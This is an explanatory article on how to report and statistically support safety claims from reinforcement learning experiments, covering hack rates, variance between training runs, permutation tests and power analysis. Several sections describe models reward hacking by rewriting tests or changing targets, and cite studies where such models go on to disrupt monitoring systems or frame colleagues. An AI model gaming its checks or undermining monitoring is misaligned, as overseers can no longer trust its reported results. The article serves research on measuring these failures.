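# Reporting standards for safety claims from reinforcement learning experiments

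## What a safety claim from a reinforcement learning experiment asserts

In reinforcement learning (RL), a scoring rule assigns a number to what a program does, and a training algorithm adjusts the program to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Researchers use RL to train simulated robots and large language models. They also use it to study safety, including whether training produces cheating or dangerous behaviour, how often it does so, and whether some change to the training prevents it. If an experiment finds that a model cheats in 2% of its attempts, that figure can be solid evidence about that one trained model but very weak evidence about the method that produced it.

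### One experiment from start to finish

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, built an environment small enough to show all the parts. It is based on Countdown, an arithmetic game in which the player combines a set of numbers into an expression that equals a target, using each number exactly once. A language model receives two short files. One contains the numbers, the target and an empty slot for the expression, and the other contains a test that checks the answer. The model can edit both files, so it can solve the puzzle, but it can also rewrite the test so that everything passes or change the target to something easy to hit.

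The model in training is the *policy*, a rule that turns what the program observes into probabilities over what it does next. One attempt at a puzzle, from start to finish, is a *rollout* (work on simulated robots usually says *episode*). After each rollout the environment runs the test and pays 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. This is the *proxy reward*, the signal that training maximises. The designer wants something slightly different, a correct expression for the original puzzle, and that is the *true objective*. Countdown-Code computes it exactly with a second check, whose result never reaches the training algorithm. A rollout with proxy reward 1 and true reward 0 is a case of *reward hacking*. Over $n$ rollouts the *hack rate* is the share of such cases:

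$$h = \frac{\text{rollouts with } R_{\text{proxy}}=1 \text{ and } R_{\text{true}}=0}{n}$$

Training alternates between collecting a batch of rollouts and updating the model. In each *update*, the algorithm compares the rewards in the batch and adjusts the model's weights slightly to make higher-reward answers more likely. Khalifa and colleagues' *training budget*, the total amount of optimisation, was five passes through 4,000 puzzles in batches of 32, or roughly 625 batches. Other studies count the budget in environment steps, rollouts or computing time. During training, researchers save copies of the model, called *checkpoints*. At the end, they measure the hack rate of one checkpoint, usually the last, on fresh puzzles without updating it further. If they have also measured earlier checkpoints, they can report the *onset step*, the first training step at which the hack rate reaches a stated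 threshold.

The *recipe* is everything researchers fix before training starts: the starting model, environment, reward, algorithm, settings and rules for ordering the data. A *run* is one complete execution of the recipe. Two runs normally produce different models because training draws random numbers throughout. The *seed* is the number that fixes those draws. In *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a study of memory in agents that act in grid worlds, the training seeds control the initial weights, the order of the training maps and the sampling of actions. A language model that starts from existing weights has few or no initial weights to draw, so the seed mainly affects the order of the problems and the words the model samples. "Five seeds" in a paper usually means five runs of one recipe.

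### Three nested sources of chance

A recipe can produce many runs, each run many checkpoints, and each checkpoint many rollouts, with chance affecting the results at each level. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) uses the same division, with metrics for variation across rollouts of a fixed policy, over time within a training run, and across runs.

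Rollouts from a frozen model vary because of ordinary sampling randomness, so the model can hack a puzzle on one attempt and solve it honestly on the next. If the true hacking rate is 2%, 1,000 independent rollouts estimate it with a standard error of $\sqrt{0.02 \times 0.98/1000}$, or about 0.4 percentage points, and more rollouts reduce this error.

Two checkpoints of one training run are not independent trials, even though the hack rate drifts and jumps as training proceeds, because the model at step 600 inherits nearly all its weights from the model at step 550. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) explicitly treats the training run as the unit of replication in its statistics, and checkpoints as repeated measurements of that run.

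*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) attributes differences between runs of the same recipe to random initialisation and to the stream of data each agent meets. In RL, the policy generates its own training data, so early differences in that data can grow. If a rollout in an early batch happens to find a hack, the hack earns reward and appears more often in the next batch. The algorithm can't reinforce the hack in a run where no early rollout finds it.

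Suppose researchers train $R$ runs, measure one checkpoint from each on $n$ rollouts, and average. If the runs are independent, and the rollouts are independent within each checkpoint, the variance of that average is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar h) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}} + \sigma^2_{\text{checkpoint}}}{R} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{rollout}}}{R\,n}$$

Raising $n$ shrinks the last term but not the first, which only more runs can reduce. Every run usually faces the same tasks, so *Memory or a Clock?* adds one term for maps that are hard for every agent and another for maps that suit some seeds better than others. The *unit of analysis* is whatever a study counts as one independent observation, such as a rollout, a checkpoint or a run. The right unit depends on the claim.

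### Five kinds of claim

The weakest claim is an existence claim, which asserts that a failure can occur. One real case, from any run and any checkpoint, is enough to support it. Such a claim is the natural product of what Patterson and colleagues call a demonstration, as opposed to a scientific study. The experimenter has to show that the case is real. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, a critique of experiments on deceptive AI, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) object to a definition of cheating at chess that included unexpected moves, because a merely bad move would qualify. They also separate capability from propensity. If a model rewrites a test when instructed to, this shows that it can do so but not whether it tends to. In *The Evaluation Differential*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026) hold that an existence claim survives even if a model behaves differently when it recognises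 a test, but only as a statement about the condition observed.

A prevalence claim states how often a failure occurs, so it needs a denominator and a sampling procedure that does not favour failures. A collection of striking transcripts cannot support such a claim. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on evidence in misalignment research, give prevalence claims a standard form: under setting S and evaluator E, behaviour B occurs at rate p. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, likewise argues that a harm rate depends not only on the model but also on how evaluators try to elicit the harm, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling protocol. For an RL experiment, the list should also include the run, the checkpoint and the training budget.

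"Method A reduces reward hacking" is a comparison. Testing it requires two arms that share the starting model, budget and evaluation but differ in the method, with several runs in each. It also requires a *positive control*, an arm in which the failure appears. If the untreated models never hack, the absence of hacking in the treated models is no evidence that the method works. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) classifies comparisons as marginal claims (that a system is at least as safe as a reference system), separate from absolute claims that a system is acceptably safe. A method that reliably cuts the hack rate from 60% to 30% supports a marginal claim, but hardly anyone would call the resulting model safe.

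An absence claim, that the failure does not occur, is harder to support. Zero hacks in a finite number of rollouts are consistent with a small positive rate, and also with a test too insensitive to detect the behaviour. To check the test's sensitivity, Kaur again proposes a positive control, in which evaluators measure how often their procedure elicits the capability from a reference model known to have it. Even with this control, testing alone may not be enough. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) observes that safety engineers traditionally support absence claims with formal analysis, operational experience, design rationale, process assurance and independent assessment as well as tests. The review criticises Google DeepMind's argument for relying almost entirely on behavioural testing.

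A guarantee is a still stronger claim, that the hack rate cannot exceed a stated value even for policies nobody has trained. Experimental runs cannot establish this, however many there are. It requires an argument from the environment's design that holds for every policy in a stated class. In Countdown-Code, for example, removing write access to the test file would prevent the model from rewriting the test after any number of updates, though it could still change the target. The argument fails if its premises about the environment are false, while the reliability of a measured rate depends on the sample.

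### One checkpoint or the whole recipe

Each of these claims, except the guarantee, which always extends beyond any one model, can be about a single saved model or the procedure that produced it, and papers often switch between the two within a paragraph. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) made this distinction for BERT, an early Google language model that thousands of papers relied on, usually through one public checkpoint. Conclusions from such work hold for the *artifact* that researchers tested, but not necessarily for the *procedure* that made it. Patterson and colleagues make a similar distinction by comparing a trained agent to one rat in a maze and an algorithm with all its settings fixed to a subspecies.

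The invented numbers below come from two runs, one of a standard recipe and one of the same recipe with a mitigation added.

| Run | Training step | Rollouts | Hacks | Hack rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 500 | 1,000 | 118 | 11.8% |
| Standard | 550 | 1,000 | 124 | 12.4% |
| Standard | 600 | 1,000 | 120 | 12.0% |
| With mitigation | 500 | 1,000 | 11 | 1.1% |
| With mitigation | 550 | 1,000 | 9 | 0.9% |
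| With mitigation | 600 | 1,000 | 10 | 1.0% |

At step 600 the two checkpoints differ by 11 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 8.9 to 13.1 if the rollouts are independent. This is strong evidence for a claim about these two checkpoints, and it justifies choosing the second over the first for tasks like those in the test.

"The mitigation reduces reward hacking" is a claim about recipes, and for that purpose the table holds one observation per arm. The usual estimate of the spread between runs,

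$$s^2 = \frac{\sum_{r=1}^{R}(h_r-\bar h)^2}{R-1},$$

has zero in the denominator when $R=1$. Six thousand rollouts do not repair this. If runs of one recipe scatter with a standard deviation of 8 points, the difference between two runs of the *same* recipe has a standard deviation of $8\sqrt{2}$, about 11.3 points, and a gap of 11 would be unremarkable with no mitigation at all. If they scatter by 1 point, the same gap is strong evidence. Nothing in the table tells these two situations apart.

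Which claim matters depends on who will rely on it. A company that ships one model owes its users a claim about that checkpoint, and until the company retrains, they have little interest in what a rerun might have produced. A paper that recommends a method needs a claim about the training recipe, because its readers will run the recipe themselves. A claim about the recipe can also fail to describe a particular checkpoint. If one run in twenty ends in constant hacking and the rest never hack, the recipe's average hacking rate is 5%, but none of the models it produces hacks at that rate.

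Every run of a recipe starts from the same base model, so adding seeds doesn't show whether a result holds for other models. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) raises this problem for studies of how language models work inside, where it is often unclear what a result on one model reveals about others. A mitigation that works in twenty runs on one base model may not work on another.

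### Simulated robots and language models

Two research traditions produce most of these claims. The older, safe RL, works largely in simulators and gives the agent a second signal beside its reward. This *constraint cost* counts unsafe events such as collisions. The standard formulation is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which goes back to Eitan Altman's 1999 book. A Markov decision process describes a task through states $s$, actions $a$ and rewards $r$, where the next state depends only on the current state and action. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents the CMDP as that ordinary process with a set of safety constraints attached. In its commonest form the task is to find the policy $\pi$ that solves

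$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t} r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t} c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d$$

Here $c$ is the cost of a step, $d$ is the limit, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor, normally just below 1, that makes later steps count for less.

The constraint limits the expected cost, so a policy can count as safe even if some episodes far exceed the limit. For example, with no discounting and a limit of 25, a policy passes if nine episodes have no cost and one has a cost of 240, because the average is 24. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses stricter versions, in which the limit must hold with probability one or at every step. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) mentions an intermediate option that replaces the average with a measure of the worst cases.

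*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) turns the formula into a measurement on a benchmark of simulated robot tasks. It trains each method for 500 million environment steps, normally with ten seeds, then runs the final policy for 128 episodes and classes it as safe if the average undiscounted cost stays below 25. In tasks where each step over a speed limit costs 1, a robot that speeds for 24 steps in every episode therefore counts as safe. The formal constraint applies from every starting state, but the measured average pools the episodes, so a policy can pass even if its cost is too high from a few starting states.

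In the newer tradition, researchers train language models. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three proxy rewards, which come from human feedback, another AI model's judgements, and automatic checkers such as unit tests. The survey also cites a definition of reward hacking that is stricter than Countdown-Code's because it requires that optimising the proxy lower the expected true reward. If a model hacks 5% of puzzles but solves more of the others than it did before training, its hack rate is 5% under Countdown-Code's definition, but it may not be reward hacking under the stricter one.

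Besides hack rates, papers in this tradition report misalignment scores, which are meant to measure whether cheating in training spreads to other bad behaviour. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, train a model on coding problems with exploitable tests, with four or five runs per condition. As a control, they run RL on a patched version of the environment that has no loopholes. Their score is the plain average of ten components. Eight come from an automated auditor, a second language model that stages conversations and has a judge rate the replies. The ninth is the share of 100 samples in which the model moves to disrupt a monitoring system, and the tenth is how often it frames a colleague for misconduct. If a model went from never framing a colleague to doing so in half the samples, its overall score would rise by only 0.05.

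## How much results differ between training runs

Papers usually report hack rates, constraint costs and misalignment scores as averages over a handful of training runs. The variance of an average over $R$ runs with $n$ rollouts each has a between-run term, which shrinks only as $R$ grows, and a rollout term, which shrinks as either $R$ or $n$ grows. A rollout takes much less compute than a training run, so $n$ tends to be large and $R$ small. The between-run term then dominates, and error bars computed from rollouts alone omit it.

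### Three runs and 3,000 rollouts

Suppose researchers run the same training recipe three times and test each final model on 1,000 rollouts. The hack rates are 2%, 5% and 20%, which average 9%.

Pooling the rollouts gives 270 hacks in 3,000 attempts, so the standard error of that average is $\sqrt{0.09\times0.91/3000}$, about 0.5 points, and the 95% interval is 9% ± 1 point. The alternative is to treat each run as one observation. The three rates have a standard deviation of 9.6 points, so the standard error of their mean is $9.6/\sqrt{3}$, or 5.6 points. Because a standard deviation estimated from three values is unreliable, the 95% interval uses a multiplier of 4.30, from Student's t distribution, instead of the usual 1.96, which gives 9% ± 24 points.

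Both calculations are correct. The ±1 is the margin of error for the average hack rate of these three models, and it would suit a company that planned to deploy all three. The ±24 covers the average across all the models the recipe could produce. The lower end of that interval is −15%, an impossible hack rate, because the t interval assumes roughly bell-shaped data. A statistician would probably transform the rates first, but three runs this scattered would still not be very informative.

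More rollouts from the same three runs would hardly improve the estimate, because rollout sampling accounts for less than 1% of the variance among the three rates. Cutting the evaluation from 1,000 rollouts per run to 100 would raise the variance of the average by only about 7%. The 3,000 rollouts estimate the recipe's mean about as precisely as 26 rollouts would, each from a separately trained model.

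Many papers use a *bootstrap* instead. The analyst draws runs at random with replacement, recomputes the average, repeats this thousands of times and reports the middle 95% of the results. With three runs there are only 27 equally likely draws. One picks the 2% run three times and another picks the 20% run three times. Each has a probability of 3.7%, which is more than the 2.5% cut off at each end, so the interval runs from 2% to 20%. A bootstrap interval can never extend beyond the best and worst runs observed, and three runs may well miss the worst that a recipe can do, even though the interval looks more sensible than −15% to 33%.

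### Averages that describe no run

In the exploitable coding environment that Jose and Stastny built, some runs learned to hack and ended with hack rates near 100%, while others never learned. The average hack rate across all runs describes none of the models, so the share of runs that end up hacking is more useful. The sample size for that share is the number of runs, regardless of how many rollouts each one receives. Timing can explain part of the difference between runs, since a run that would have started hacking just after the last update counts as clean.

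Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, found a similar pattern when they taught language models to reason in Greek. They used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and measured accuracy rather than safety. Three runs that differed only in their seed scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The low-scoring run also failed to answer in the requested format on 41% of items, compared with 10% and 3% for the others. They interpret this as an occasional failure that affects roughly one run in three, which is plausible, but one bad run in three is compatible with a true frequency anywhere from about 1% to 91%.

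Some standard remedies for noisy averages make this problem worse. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) recommends the *interquartile mean*, which discards the lowest and highest quarter of the scores and averages the rest. It also recommends a *stratified bootstrap*, which resamples runs separately within each task so that every task keeps its weight. Trimming prevents one lucky run from making an algorithm look good at video games, but in safety work the extreme runs are often the finding. If two runs out of eight hack on every rollout and six never do, the mean hack rate is 25% and the interquartile mean is zero. The stratified bootstrap is still suitable for safety measurements, but the trimming is not. The reliability metrics of Chan and colleagues include the average over the worst runs, which is better suited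 to measuring failures.

### Measurements of the spread

The problem has been familiar in RL since at least 2018, when Henderson, Islam and colleagues published *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*. They ran one algorithm ten times with identical settings on a simulated running robot and split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves were so far apart that a reader could have thought they came from two different algorithms.

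Tomilin and colleagues did a similar check for safe RL on their CRAX benchmark. They trained eight algorithms with 20 seeds each on all eight tasks at the lowest difficulty, then calculated how wide the 95% interval around the final score would have been with fewer seeds. As a percentage of the mean, the half-width averaged about 90% with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five, and narrowed slowly after that. With ten seeds it was about 5% on the easiest tasks and 30% on the hardest. It was still about 30% on the hardest tasks with twenty seeds, because the agent occasionally fails to learn a useful policy. These percentages combine reward and cost in one average, so they do not show how noisy the safety measurements are on their own.

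Widths of that size can affect whether we can conclude that a method stays under CRAX's cost limit of 25. For a method with a measured cost of 20, a half-width of 22% gives an interval from 15.6 to 24.4, just under the limit. A half-width of 40% gives an interval from 12 to 28, so we can't tell whether the method stays under the limit.

A narrow interval from a few runs can also be misleading. On two of the tasks, the first three runs happened to agree, so the interval from three seeds was narrower than the interval from twenty. A researcher who stopped at three would have seen no sign of a problem.

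Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, measured a failure rate in a driving simulator. They gave the agent a reward bonus based on how well a pretrained image model matched the scene to descriptions of good driving, and counted an episode as a catastrophe if its cost exceeded four times the limit. In the hardest setting, with ten runs per arm and 50 episodes per run, the catastrophe rate fell from 31.6% to 19.4%, a reduction of 12.2 points. Treating the episodes as independent would give a margin of about 5 points either way. The interval they report, calculated by resampling runs, is 3.2 to 21.8 points.

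Tetteh and Fleming also trained the configuration with the bonus a second time. The two sets of runs differed in catastrophe rate by 6.8 to 8.2 points, depending on the setting. In the hardest setting, the two sets shared four seeds, and on those alone the difference was 11.5 points, almost as large as the effect of the bonus. They conclude that they can detect the direction of the effect but can't estimate its size precisely, which seems about right.

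That 11.5-point gap also shows that runs with the same seed can still give different results. Parallel processors can add up the same numbers in a different order each time, which slightly changes the rounding, and RL can amplify these small differences. *LODESTAR* (Hsu, Ko and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect separately from that of changing the seed. It used RL to train a model that writes a short instruction for a question-answering system, and scored the answers by F1, a measure of overlap with the correct answer. Repeating a run with the same seed changed the score by 0.0010, while the scores from three different seeds had a standard deviation of 0.0054.

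Their method's average gain was 0.0191, which they describe as more than ten times the noisiest level of variation. The gain is that large relative to the difference between same-seed runs, but it is only about 3.5 times the spread between seeds. A single rerun is also weak evidence that same-seed differences are generally small, especially given the driving result. The seed in LODESTAR controlled only how the training questions were grouped and ordered, while the trainer's own seed was held fixed. "Three seeds" in another paper may cover more or fewer sources of randomness.

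Results also vary between seeds in supervised fine-tuning, where the model does not generate its own training data. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small language models on two harmless instruction datasets, with five seeds for each combination. They measured harmfulness as the share of 440 unsafe requests that each model fulfilled. In the most extreme case, a one-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another, though some of that gap is probably sampling noise in the replies. Fine-tuning raised average harmfulness substantially in every combination, so the direction of the effect is clear. But anyone who tested a mitigation in this setting with only one run with it and one without could mistake a nine-point difference between seeds for an effect of the mitigation.

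The word "seed" is also confusing because researchers use seeds when they evaluate a finished model as well as when they train one. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, evaluated nine existing models 20 times each without retraining them. Scores for the same model varied by up to 15 points on a 30-question mathematics test, where each question is worth 3.3 points, and by up to 13 points on a 40-question one. When they re-evaluated small models that others had trained with RL, the gains fell within the variation in the starting model's own scores. They recommend averaging at least ten evaluations.

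Using several evaluation seeds is good practice for small tests, but it reduces only the variance from rollouts. Ten evaluation seeds on one trained model still amount to one training run ($R=1$). "Averaged over ten seeds" can mean ten training runs or ten tests of one trained model, and only the ten training runs support a claim about the training recipe.

### A safety comparison with four or five runs per arm

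The experiment by Jose and Stastny shows how much a few training runs can establish when they are analysed properly. They started from a finding by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) that a language model that learns to hack its training tasks can become misaligned more broadly. The same study found that *inoculation prompting*, which tells the model in the training prompt that hacking is acceptable in this case, prevents the broader misalignment even though the model still hacks.

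Jose and Stastny generated about 56,000 synthetic documents that present reward hacking as a way for developers to find and patch vulnerabilities. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on these documents to test whether it could absorb that message before RL. They then ran RL for 24 steps on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, with four runs from the document-trained model, five from the ordinary model, and another group of runs with an inoculation prompt.

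The documents had worked by the usual checks, since the model spoke favourably of reward hacking even when an interviewer argued against it. However, they appeared to increase misalignment after RL. The four document-trained runs had misalignment scores between 0.37 and 0.55, while the five ordinary runs scored between 0.25 and 0.36.

The error bars in the paper's main chart come from evaluation samples pooled across runs. Jose and Stastny acknowledge in an appendix that this treats each sample, rather than each run, as the unit of analysis and so can understate the variation between runs. In the same appendix, they reduce each run to one score, plot every run as a dot and apply an *exact permutation test*.

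The test starts from the assumption that the documents made no difference. In that case the nine scores are nine draws from the same source, and it is an accident which four carry the label "documents". There are

$$\binom{9}{4}=126$$

ways to hand out the four labels. The analyst computes the difference between the group means for each of them, and the p-value is the share of labellings whose difference is at least as large, in either direction, as the real one. Here the document-trained runs hold the four highest scores, and no other labelling matches the gap. The p-value is 1/126, or 0.008.

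With groups of four and five, no result could have produced a smaller value. A p-value of 0.008 therefore means that the two groups separated completely, and it would have been the same had the gap between them been ten times larger. The minimum depends only on the number of runs:

| Runs in the two arms | Ways to assign the labels | Smallest two-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 and 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
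| 4 and 5 | 126 | 0.008 |
| 5 and 5 | 252 | 0.008 |

When the arms are equal in size, swapping all the labels reverses the gap without changing its size, so at least two labellings always give a gap as large as the observed one. With three runs per arm, there are 20 labellings, so the smallest possible p-value in a two-sided permutation test is 2/20, or 0.10. The test therefore cannot reach significance at the 0.05 level, even if all three runs in one arm always hack and all three in the other never do. A one-sided test can just reach 0.05, as Tetteh and Fleming point out about their own three-seed comparisons. A t-test can give a smaller p-value from the same six runs, but only by assuming a distribution shape that six runs are too few to confirm.

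The bootstrap and the exact test disagree in Tetteh and Fleming's easiest driving setting. With three runs per arm, the reward bonus *raised* the catastrophe rate from 14.0% to 32.7%. The bootstrap interval for the increase, 5.3 to 35.3 points, excluded zero, but the increase could not reach significance under the exact test. The exact test is safer to rely on here because a bootstrap over three runs tends to give intervals that are too narrow. The increase is still concerning enough to justify more runs.

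Jose and Stastny's result holds when one component of the score, the disruption of a monitoring system, is removed. The document-trained model already behaved worse on that component before any RL. Without it, the p-value is 0.016 against the ordinary runs and 0.024 against the runs with an inoculation prompt, which corresponds to two and three labellings out of 126. They also tested whether such documents can steer later training, using other documents that linked reward hacking with consequentialist ethics. Models trained on these became more consequentialist once they had learned to hack, so the technique can have an effect in the intended direction.

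All four document-trained runs seem to start from the same document-trained model, so the permutation test accounts for chance variation during RL but not for chance variation in generating the documents or training on them. If that model was unusual, all four runs inherited its peculiarities. Jose and Stastny also note that they used a single base model and a single environment.

The evidence on inoculation prompting conflicts. Jose and Stastny found that models trained with the prompt scored about as low as models that had never learned to hack, in line with MacDiarmid and colleagues. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), at the UK AI Security Institute, built open-source environments to replicate the original work and, according to Jose and Stastny, found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting on the models they tested.

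Differences in testing probably do not explain the whole disagreement, because Jose and Stastny adapted two of their evaluations partly from Golechha and colleagues. More seeds in either study would not resolve it, since they would only make the estimate more precise for that study's own combination of model and environment. Results also vary between combinations, which adds a variance term that is divided by the number of combinations tried, and that number is very small here. The three studies support the claim that inoculation prompting has worked in some settings, for reasons nobody has yet isolated. The finding about documents does not depend on this dispute, because it compares arms within one set-up.

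### How many runs a comparison needs

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer introduced power analysis to deep RL in *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018). A test's *power* is the probability that it detects a difference when one exists, and researchers conventionally aim for 80%.

Take two arms with $R$ runs each, and let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation between runs of the same recipe. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/R}$. A two-sided test at the 5% level reports a difference if the observed gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors. The observed gap scatters around the true difference $\Delta$, and it clears that threshold 80% of the time if $\Delta$ lies a further 0.84 standard errors above it. So $\Delta=(1.96+0.84)\,\sigma\sqrt{2/R}$, and solving for $R$ gives

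$$R=\frac{2\sigma^2(1.96+0.84)^2}{\Delta^2}\approx 15.7\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of runs.

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, applies this formula to RL on language models with a measured $\sigma$ of 0.05, or 5 points. The results are 16 runs per arm for a 5-point difference, 44 for 3 points and 99 for 2 points. The arithmetic holds up:

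| True difference | Formula result | Verma's figure | Allowing for an estimated $\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 15.7 | 16 | 17 |
| 3 points | 43.6 | 44 | 45 |
| 2 points | 98.1 | 99 | 100 |

Verma's printed code rounds the constants and returns 98.0 for the 2-point case, but unrounded constants give 98.1, which rounds up to 99 runs per arm. The last column adds about one run per arm because researchers must estimate $\sigma$ from the same runs. According to one caption in the chapter, three seeds are enough to defend a 5-point gain, which contradicts the formula and the table beneath the caption. With three runs per arm, the chance of detecting a 5-point gain is about 23%.

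The $\sigma$ in the formula has to be the spread between independent runs. Verma warns against substituting the variation between checkpoints of one run, or the sampling error of the test set, since neither measures how much results differ from run to run. Lowering $\sigma$ is an alternative to adding runs. One of Verma's configurations, which stored the model's weights at lower numerical precision, had about a third of the usual standard deviation and needed around 7 runs, compared with 56 for the standard configuration. But changing the training set-up also changes the recipe, so the conclusion then applies to the modified version.

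A small pilot gives an unreliable estimate of how many runs an experiment needs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos put their standard deviation of 4.4 points into the same formula, with 90% power, and found that they would need about 11 runs per arm to confirm their largest effect and about 40 for a smaller one. They lacked the resources for either and stopped interpreting the differences in accuracy. But their standard deviation comes from only three runs. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for a standard deviation estimated from three values extends from about half the estimate to six times it. Because the formula squares $\sigma$, the number of runs they actually need could be anywhere from a quarter of the calculated number to nearly forty times it.

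Split outcomes can make an apparently enormous effect hard to confirm. Imagine a mitigation that lowers the average hack rate from 60% to 30%. If individual runs stay close to their arm's average, with a standard deviation of 8 points, the formula gives two runs per arm, although an exact permutation test would need four. Now suppose instead that 60% of untreated runs hack all the time and the rest never do, and that the mitigation reduces the share of hacking runs to 30%. When a share $q$ of runs hacks, the variance between runs is $q(1-q)$, so the calculation becomes

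$$R=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.6\times0.4+0.3\times0.7)}{0.3^2}\approx 39.2$$

That means 40 runs per arm for the same two averages. Researchers need a few repeated runs to know which case they are in.

### When a run is too expensive to repeat

One objection is that nobody will train a frontier model sixteen times, the number of runs the formula gives. If safety researchers insisted on it, they could study only small models, whose behaviour may be a poor guide to that of the systems people use.

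Budgets and computing time shape these experiments. Hsu and colleagues chose a model with four billion parameters because their budget allowed them to train it three times. Tomilin and colleagues estimate that their full set of experiments, which took two weeks on one graphics processor, would have taken close to a year on the older simulator. But even a large model can be trained several times if each run is short. Jose and Stastny completed four or five runs per condition with a 70-billion-parameter model because each run lasted only 24 steps.

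One training run is still enough to show that a behavior can occur, or to refute the claim that a recipe never produces a failure. It is also enough for a claim about the one model that a company releases, but in that case the effort should go into more rollouts and a wider range of tests.

A comparison between methods is harder to support when each method has only one run. Researchers then have to take a value of $\sigma$ from elsewhere, perhaps from repeated runs at a smaller scale. The gap between the two runs must exceed $1.96\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, or about $2.8\sigma$. This threshold is 14 points if $\sigma$ is 5 points, and 27 points if $\sigma$ is 9.6 points, as in the three-run example. A fall from 70% to 10% would exceed both thresholds.

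However, this reasoning fails if half the runs of a recipe hack constantly and the other half never do. Two runs of that recipe will then disagree completely half the time. In a quarter of such experiments, the "control" run will hack and the "mitigated" run will not, even though no mitigation is at work. These studies also don't show whether between-run variance shrinks or grows with scale, since none of them repeats a frontier-scale run. A paper that borrows $\sigma$ should therefore state that the value is an assumption.

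Repeating only the arm that takes less compute has limited benefit. With one treated run and $R$ control runs, the smallest possible p-value in a permutation test is $1/(R+1)$, so reaching 0.05 requires at least 19 control runs.

A more practical compromise is to repeat only part of the training. Researchers can train one model up to the stage they want to study, save it, and start several runs from that checkpoint. The repeats then measure only the variation caused by randomness after the checkpoint, so any claim based on them has to be limited to that part of training.

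## How the training budget changes the finding

More runs make a measured hack rate more precise, but only for the amount of training that each run received. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model on an incomplete set of tests and also graded its programs on the complete set. The share of programs that passed the complete set peaked at 49% near step 100, then fell to 12%. The hack rate did not stay above 25% until about step 164, and it eventually rose to about 65%. Researchers who stopped at step 100 would therefore have accurately described the training recipe as useful, while stopping at step 200 would have led them to describe it, also accurately, as one that teaches cheating.

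### Discovery

RL can only reinforce behaviour that the policy actually produces. Suppose an exploit has a probability $p$ of 1 in 100,000 per rollout. The chance that it appears at least once in $N$ independent rollouts is

$$1-(1-p)^N\approx 1-e^{-pN}$$

A pilot of 20,000 rollouts has $pN=0.2$, so it has about an 18% chance of finding the exploit. With 2 million rollouts, the chance of missing it is $e^{-20}$, or about 2 in a billion. About four out of five pilots would therefore show no hacking for a recipe that almost always finds the exploit at full scale. Repeating the pilot with different seeds helps only somewhat. Five pilots total 100,000 rollouts, and there is still a 37% chance that all five miss the exploit.

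Published experiments often have training budgets in the range where the budget affects whether an exploit appears. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 RL runs on coding problems, with an average of about 59,000 rollouts per run. In a run of that length, an exploit with a 1-in-100,000 chance of appearing in each rollout would appear at least once about 45% of the time.

The formula assumes that $p$ stays constant until the exploit first appears, but training can raise or lower it. A model that gets better at editing files may become more likely to find the exploit. If the model instead settles on honest solutions, $p$ falls, and later rollouts add less to the chance of seeing the exploit than the formula predicts.

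### Amplification

One hack in one batch doesn't always spread. Many of these experiments use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that samples several rollouts for the same problem. It scores each rollout by how far its reward lies above or below the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. With a pass-or-fail reward and a share $m$ of the group passing, each passing rollout gets a score of

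$$\frac{1-m}{\sqrt{m(1-m)}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-m}{m}}$$

If one of 16 rollouts hacks the test and the other 15 fail, the hack scores 3.9. If eight honest solutions also pass, it scores 0.9, and if all 16 rollouts pass, it scores zero. Training therefore reinforces a hack most strongly on problems the model cannot yet solve. This may be why the models that Deng and colleagues trained on easy problems before hard ones began hacking earlier than models trained in many other orders. The hard problems came together late in training, when honest solutions were rare and did little to lower a hack's score.

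Once hacks appear regularly, the hack rate can seem to rise suddenly. If each update multiplies the odds of hacking by 1.1, a model that starts at a hack rate of 0.1% needs about 42 updates to reach 5%, but only 31 more to reach 50%. Researchers who stopped at update 40 would see a rate below 5% and might call the problem minor.

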